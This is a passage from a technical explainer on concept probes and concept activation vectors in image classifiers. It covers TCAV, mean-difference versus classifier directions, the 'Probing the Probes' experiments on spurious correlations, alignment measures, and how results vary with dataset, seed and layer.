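The poor result at $\gamma = 0$ may also have a statistical cause. Computing that direction requires inverting the covariance matrix of 384 activations, and Fel and colleagues estimated this matrix from a validation set of 512 photographs of 256 birds. The inverse is sensitive to noise, especially in directions with little variance. An ordinary logistic probe did better than the least-squares direction, though worse than the mean difference. Repeating the experiment with many more photographs would show how much of the gap is due to noise in the estimate.

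The choice also matters when deleting a concept from the activations. Fel and colleagues show that removing the classifier direction leaves information that another linear classifier can recover. In the two-activation example, a new classifier would still detect the concept with 59% accuracy. After removing the mean difference, a linear classifier would do no better than chance, because the remaining activation $x_2$ has the same average in both groups.

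### What a derivative shows about use

TCAV and RR-ClArC both rely on a derivative, which describes the effect of a very small change in the activations. In an intervention, a researcher makes a larger change and measures the new output. The researcher can add a multiple of $v$ to the activations, remove their component along $v$, or replace that component with its value from another photograph.

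If the rest of the network is linear, the logit changes in proportion to the step, so an intervention gives no information beyond the derivative. Fel and colleagues use this to prove that all their reliance penalties lead to the same solution in a linear model.

In a non-linear network, the results can differ. Suppose $s$ is the amount of stripes along $v$, and the zebra logit is the smaller of $s$ and 1. In a typical zebra photograph, $s$ is 3. The derivative is zero because adding more stripes no longer changes the logit. Removing the stripes lowers the logit by 1, and replacing them with those of a faintly striped animal, for which $s = 0.5$, lowers it by 0.5. If every zebra photograph is like this, the TCAV score is 0 even though the network relies on stripes. TCAV is particularly prone to this problem because it usually uses photographs of the class itself, which are likely to contain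 the concept already.

Intervening on the activations doesn't correct a wrong direction. When the logit is $x_2$, as in the earlier table, adding the classifier direction (1, −0.8) to the activations lowers the logit by 0.8. This correctly measures the effect of that change, but adding the concept to a photograph would never change the activations in that way. A large step can also push the activations into a state that no photograph produces, which raises the same doubts about validity as using a photograph with holes in it.

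Changing the image itself provides a check on the direction. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much a logit changes when the activations move along a concept vector, and compares this with the change when an image without the concept is replaced by one with it. The faithfulness ratio reached 0.88 for abstract concepts in the larger models. A match on one logit is limited evidence, because a badly aligned vector can produce the right change if the step is long enough. If the logit is $x_1$, adding (1, −0.8) raises it by 1, just as the concept does, but also lowers any logit that depends on $x_2$. Comparing the changes in many logits would reveal the difference.

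*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) tests directions without using a logit. Its method learns two vectors for each concept, one to detect it and one to represent how it appears in the activations. The method then optimises the activations to increase the detector's output and records the direction in which they move. In about 90% of cases, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the second vector. That is far better than chance in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so the classifier direction in the two-activation example, at 39 degrees from the concept, would also have scored above 0.7.

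Even with the right direction, the signs of derivatives can be a poor guide to a network's behaviour. Pahde and colleagues corrected VGG16 for timestamps using either logistic regression or the mean difference, then computed TCAV scores along the true direction for each image. The scores were 0.07 away from neutral with logistic regression and 0.10 away with the mean difference, with standard errors of 0.02, so by this measure the two corrections worked about equally well. But when every test image had a timestamp, the network corrected with logistic regression was 37% accurate, while the one corrected with the mean difference was 69% accurate.

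## A concept probe trained without images of the concept

Pahde and colleagues could check their concept directions because they had planted the concepts themselves. Most concept probes, though, learn from ordinary photographs, where objects appear in their usual surroundings. Cars are usually on roads, so a car probe can do well by detecting roads. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke test how accurate a probe can be when it learns only from such clues.

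### Training on the first probe's mistakes

The test network was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and the probes used activations from the first block of its last stage. The concepts came from Broden, a collection that combines four labelled image datasets. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues chose the 148 objects that appeared in at least 150 images and covered at least 1% of the image area. For each object, they did the following:

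1. Train a standard probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it.
2. Run this probe on more images without the object, and collect 50 that it wrongly accepts.
3. Train a second probe to separate these false positives from the original 50 images without the object.
4. Test both probes on 100 new images with the object and 100 without it.

The second probe's training set contained no labelled examples of the object. Its average accuracy was still 74%, compared with 81% for the standard probe and 50% for guessing.

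If 80% of horse photographs and 20% of other photographs show a pasture, a probe that detects only pastures will be 80% accurate at finding horses. The actual false positives suggested that the probes relied on similar clues, such as sky for "building" and roads for "car".

For "dog", however, the clues seemed to be features of living animals. Fur and four legs are part of a dog even though other animals have them too, whereas a road isn't part of a car. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues call a feature spurious if it predicts the concept without being necessary for it. That definition covers both fur and roads, so the 74% doesn't show how much of a probe's accuracy comes from backgrounds. Missing labels could also have contributed to the figure, if some images labelled as lacking the object contained it.

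The directions of the two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, or an angle of about 52 degrees. For comparison, the standard directions for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44, and those for "countertop" and "toilet", the most similar pair of different concepts, had a similarity of 0.54. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the standard probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations.

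The similarity is weaker evidence for this than the accuracy, because the two probes share their 50 negative images. Take three random sets of images from the same pool, and let $A$, $B$ and $N$ be the deviations of their average activations from the pool's average. In a space with many dimensions, these deviations are nearly at right angles to one another. If each has length 1, then

$$\frac{(A-N)\cdot(B-N)}{\|A-N\|\,\|B-N\|} \approx \frac{N \cdot N}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = \frac{1}{2}$$

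Two mean-difference directions with the same negative images can therefore have a similarity of about 0.5 even if none of the image sets shows any concept. Classifier directions can do much the same when there are few images. A better baseline would be a second probe trained on 50 random images in place of the false positives. That probe should be only about 50% accurate, so shared negatives can't explain the 74%.

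### Why a hundred images are easy to separate

Every standard probe separated its training images perfectly. The chosen layer produces 2,048 channels on a 7 by 7 grid, or 100,352 activations. Each probe has a weight for every activation but only 100 training images.

These probes could have fitted random labels as perfectly as the real ones. In $n - 1$ dimensions, a linear boundary can separate $n$ points under any labelling, barring special arrangements, so a hundred images need only 99 dimensions. For example, a straight line in a plane can divide three points into any two groups unless the points all lie on one line, in which case it can't separate the middle point from the outer two.

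The training images also leave most of the direction undetermined. Adding to it a vector at right angles to all 100 sets of activations doesn't change any training image's score, and such vectors span more than 100,000 dimensions. The direction the researcher gets therefore depends on the training procedure. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used no penalty on large weights, so the loss keeps falling as the weights grow and never reaches a minimum. Stochastic gradient descent then approaches the direction with the widest margin, which is the one an SVM finds, but Adam produced noticeably different weights.

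### Pooled activations, object outlines and combined losses

One way to narrow the choice is to sum each channel over the grid before training the probe. The probe then has one weight per channel, or 2,048 in total. That is still more than enough to separate 100 images, but the probe can no longer weight a feature differently at different positions.

Another option is to use the object's outline, which Broden provides. The researchers shrank the outlines to the size of the grid and trained a segmentation probe to score cells inside the outline high and the rest low, with binary cross-entropy at each cell. The resulting direction should depend on features located on the object.

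Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also combined the two approaches. Their mixed probe averages the classifier and segmentation directions. Their joint probe is a single direction trained on both losses, with 99% of the weight on the classification loss.

### Three measures of alignment

To test whether a direction represents the intended object, they proposed three measures:

- **Hard accuracy** is the probe's accuracy after the background of each test image has been replaced with a random image that doesn't contain the object.
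- **The segmentation score** is the share of the probe's positive evidence that falls inside the object's outline.
- **Augmentation robustness** measures how little the probe's output changes when the researchers flip an image, remove its colour, add noise or replace its background.

For the segmentation score, they divide the probe's output among the 49 cells. Cell $r$, with activations $a_r$ and weights $v_r$, receives

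$$\phi_r = v_r \cdot a_r + \frac{b}{49}$$

where $b$ is the probe's bias. These values add up exactly to the output, but spreading the bias evenly is a choice that affects the score. Suppose an image has only four cells, with contributions of 4 from the car and 3, 1 and 0 from elsewhere, and the bias is −4. Each cell loses 1, which leaves 3, 2, 0 and −1, so the car receives 3/5 of the positive evidence. Without the bias, it would receive 4/8.

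The table gives average results with 50 training images of each kind. "Flattened" probes have a separate weight for every channel and position.

| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, flattened | 83% | 55% | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Mean difference, flattened | 80% | 54% | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Segmentation, flattened | 63% | 59% | 0.23 | 0.99 |
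| Mixed, flattened | 83% | 57% | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| Classifier, pooled | 85% | 57% | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| Mean difference, pooled | 82% | 54% | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| Segmentation, pooled | 73% | 61% | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| Mixed, pooled | 85% | 59% | 0.21 | 0.97 |

Changing the background removed most of the classifier's advantage over guessing. Segmentation probes had the lowest ordinary accuracy but held up best on new backgrounds. Pooling improved the classifier on every measure in the table, even though it left the classifier with far fewer weights. The joint probe, which isn't shown, did slightly worse than the plain classifier on both kinds of accuracy, and the researchers found it hard to optimise.

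The fall in hard accuracy probably overstates the reliance on backgrounds. An object pasted onto an unrelated scene is an unfamiliar input for the network, and some of these objects cover only a few percent of the image. Accuracy also depends on a threshold chosen for ordinary photographs. If new backgrounds lower every score, a probe can reject nearly all the images and be about 50% accurate, even though images with the object still score higher than those without it. A threshold-free measure such as AUC would avoid this problem.

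The segmentation probes' lead on the segmentation score mostly confirms that their training worked, because they trained on the same kind of outlines that the score uses. Their lead in hard accuracy is better evidence because they did not train on images with replaced backgrounds.

Robustness is the least informative of the three measures. If a change to the image alters the activations by $\Delta a$, and the direction $v$ has length 1, the score is

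$$R = 1 - \text{average of } \frac{|v \cdot \Delta a|}{\|\Delta a\|}$$

In a space with $d$ dimensions, a random direction scores about $1 - \sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$ on average. With 100,352 activations, that is 0.997, higher than the score of any flattened probe in the table. A probe can therefore be robust because its direction is unrelated to the image.

### A building probe that uses the corners

Heatmaps of the probes' outputs showed that, for "building" and some other concepts, the classifier often relied on the upper corners of the image. Other visualisations had missed this. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that the classifier was detecting sky, which indicates an outdoor scene. They were surprised that the heatmap highlighted only a corner rather than the whole sky. They suggest this is because convolutional layers pad the edges of an image, which lets the network encode position.

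A probe on flattened activations can use position even if the network doesn't encode it, because the probe can put a large weight on sky in the corner cells and small weights on sky elsewhere. This could help if buildings rarely reach the corners. Pooled probes can't weight cells separately, and they showed the pattern much less. Padding may explain what remained of it.

### Why the classifier and the mean difference were so similar

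Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that the mean difference and the classifier gave surprisingly similar directions, whose visualisations were usually indistinguishable. Given the results of Pahde and colleagues, one might have expected the mean difference to represent the objects better. The two directions were almost identical with a training size of 10, but clearly different with 50. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, by Wenkmann and Garreau, also reports very similar directions across methods.

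The geometry of small datasets offers an explanation. The widest-margin direction is a weighted sum of the training activations,

$$w = \sum_i \alpha_i t_i a_i$$

where $t_i$ is 1 for images with the concept and −1 for the others, and no weight $\alpha_i$ is negative. The mean difference has the same form, with equal weights within each group. When there are few images and many dimensions, nearly every image tends to lie on the edge of the margin, and the weights are often similar. The classifier then has little information about how the activations vary together, which is what would separate it from the mean difference.

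More data helps the classifier by providing exceptions. Suppose one feature records horse shape and always matches the label, while another records pasture and matches it 99% of the time. If the training set has no exceptions, the two features are identical on it, and the widest-margin direction is (1, 1). One image of a horse on a beach, or of an empty pasture, changes that direction to (1, 0). The mean difference stays at about (1, 0.98) however many images there are.

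| Images in each group | Chance of at least one exception |
|---|---|
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 63% |
| 250 | 99% |

In the experiments, the classifier's accuracy improved steadily as the training size increased from 10 to 250, while the mean difference did well with little data but didn't improve with more.

The results with planted concepts are compatible with this, because the timestamps that Pahde and colleagues added didn't change the rest of the image. In Broden, however, photographs with cars also have more roads than photographs without cars, so the mean difference includes roads. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest that the mean difference may be useful for removing a bias from a network because it captures everything correlated with the concept.

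### Different images and random seeds

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) kept the network fixed and changed the dataset used to train the probes. They obtained directions for 32 concepts in a ResNet-18 scene classifier, once from ADE20k and once from Pascal, two of the datasets in Broden. Both sets of directions detected the concepts well, with average AUCs of 92% and 88%, but the average cosine similarity between a concept's two directions was only about 0.08. They suspect this is because the datasets differ in content; for example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images.

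The similarity can be low even when the network represents the concept the same way in both datasets. In the earlier example of two activations with a correlation of 0.8, the best classifier direction was (1, −0.8). If the correlation were −0.8 in another dataset, the best direction would be (1, 0.8). The cosine similarity between these directions is only 0.22, although the concept has the same effect in both datasets. Comparing the mean differences would help rule out this explanation, and comparing directions from two halves of the same dataset would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

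The choice of negative images matters too, though researchers usually put more thought into the positive ones. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied a melanoma classifier with concepts such as regular and irregular blood vessels. With random skin images as negatives, the probes for medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate. Using images labelled as lacking the concept raised accuracy to 60–75%, but directions with opposite meanings were then often the most similar to each other. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this happened because the opposite concepts shared their negative images, as the two probes in the false-positive experiment did. They concluded that neither set of medical probes could produce meaningful TCAV scores.

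Even with the same concept images, the random seed can have a large effect on a probe. Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial TCAV*, trained a "cat's tail" probe on a VGG16 network with 50 seeds and used it to find photographs of cats. It found between 18% and 86% of them, depending on the seed. Their remedy pushes the training examples away from the boundary between positive and negative examples and averages several classifiers. This raised the average share found from 52% to 81% and reduced the standard deviation from 21 to 6 percentage points. But their negative examples were random arrays of numbers instead of photographs, so the instability may be less severe in ordinary use.

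Wenkmann and Garreau showed that when the concept images stay the same, the variance of the direction falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images. But the variance of the TCAV score often stops falling, because the score counts only whether each derivative is positive. If a photograph's true derivative is zero, its estimate is equally likely to be positive or negative, however small the error becomes. They therefore recommend one large set of random images for a stable direction, but several runs with smaller sets for a stable TCAV score.

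Schnoor, Said and colleagues (*α-TCAV*, 2026) question the advice to split the images between runs. They use all the images to compute one direction and replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth function, $\Phi(\alpha S)$, where $S$ is the derivative, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\alpha$ controls how sharp the transition from 0 to 1 is. Suppose two runs give derivatives of 0.01 and −0.01 for the same photograph. The ordinary count is 1 in one run and 0 in the other, whereas the smooth version with $\alpha = 10$ gives 0.54 and 0.46. If the errors are normally distributed, one choice of $\alpha$ matches the average multi-run score without increasing its variance.

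### Layers, related concepts and position

A researcher also has to choose which layer to probe. Nicolson and colleagues tested "striped" in a ResNet-50, and their probes were more than 96% accurate in every layer they tried. In a late layer, stripes appeared to make "tiger" and "leopard" more likely, while in earlier layers they appeared to have no effect.

Directions from different layers generally can't have exactly the same effect, because the network transforms the activations between those layers. Suppose the only step between two layers is a ReLU. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the next layer's activation by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 has no effect, so no single change in the later layer can match both cases.

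Nicolson and colleagues measured how often the layers disagree by comparing each TCAV score with the average for random directions. If a share $q$ of the layers is above that average, the consistency score is $|2q - 1|$. It is 1 when all layers fall on the same side of the average, 0.5 when three out of four do, and 0 when they are evenly split. The mean consistency score across 16 concepts and six classes in the ResNet-50 was 0.87. The score was 0 in 2% of cases and 0.5 or less in 14%. One layer is therefore usually a fair guide to the others, but it is not reliable enough to base a conclusion on alone.

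Nicolson and colleagues also built Elements, a dataset of computer-generated shapes, to study concepts that occur together. In one version, every red shape was a triangle. The directions for "red" and "triangle" became more similar, and "red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour wasn't part of the class definition. The network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so Nicolson and colleagues think it's unlikely that the network used colour.

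That inference is plausible but not certain, because red could raise the logit without being needed for a correct classification. Changing the colour of each triangle and recording the logit would show whether the high score came from the direction or from the network.

A direction can encode position in the same way. When the probe's training images showed stripes only on the left, its weights were concentrated on the left. Nicolson and colleagues used such directions to test a network trained to recognise "striped triangles on the left". Directions for stripes and triangles on the left had high TCAV scores for this class, while scores for the right-side directions often didn't differ significantly from those for random directions. Dependence on position can therefore be a flaw in a probe meant to detect stripes anywhere, but it can also help test whether a network treats all positions alike.

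### All the probes still responded to dogs

Despite these problems, every type of probe in *Probing the Probes* captured something relevant to dogs. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds among its 1,000 classes, so a good "dog" direction should affect those classes more than others. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed TCAV scores for every class. Moving the activations towards "dog" raised the probability of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes. With pooled activations, the different probes gave almost the same scores.

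A score of 70% may understate the effect because the test used probabilities. If the network already assigns nearly all of the probability for a photograph to dog breeds, the probabilities of those breeds can't all rise together.

However, a direction for animals in general might also raise the scores for dog breeds. The false positives for "dog" pointed to animal features, and some primate classes also had raised scores, although pooling reduced this. Running the same test on the probe trained without dogs would help check this possibility. If that probe's direction raised the dog breeds' scores just as often, the 70% would not be evidence that the standard probe had found anything specific to dogs.

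The result also depended on the layer. Several late layers showed no clear rise for dog breeds, even though linear probes generally separate concepts more easily in deeper layers. A researcher who chose the layer with the most accurate probe could therefore conclude that the network's dog classes don't depend on "dog".
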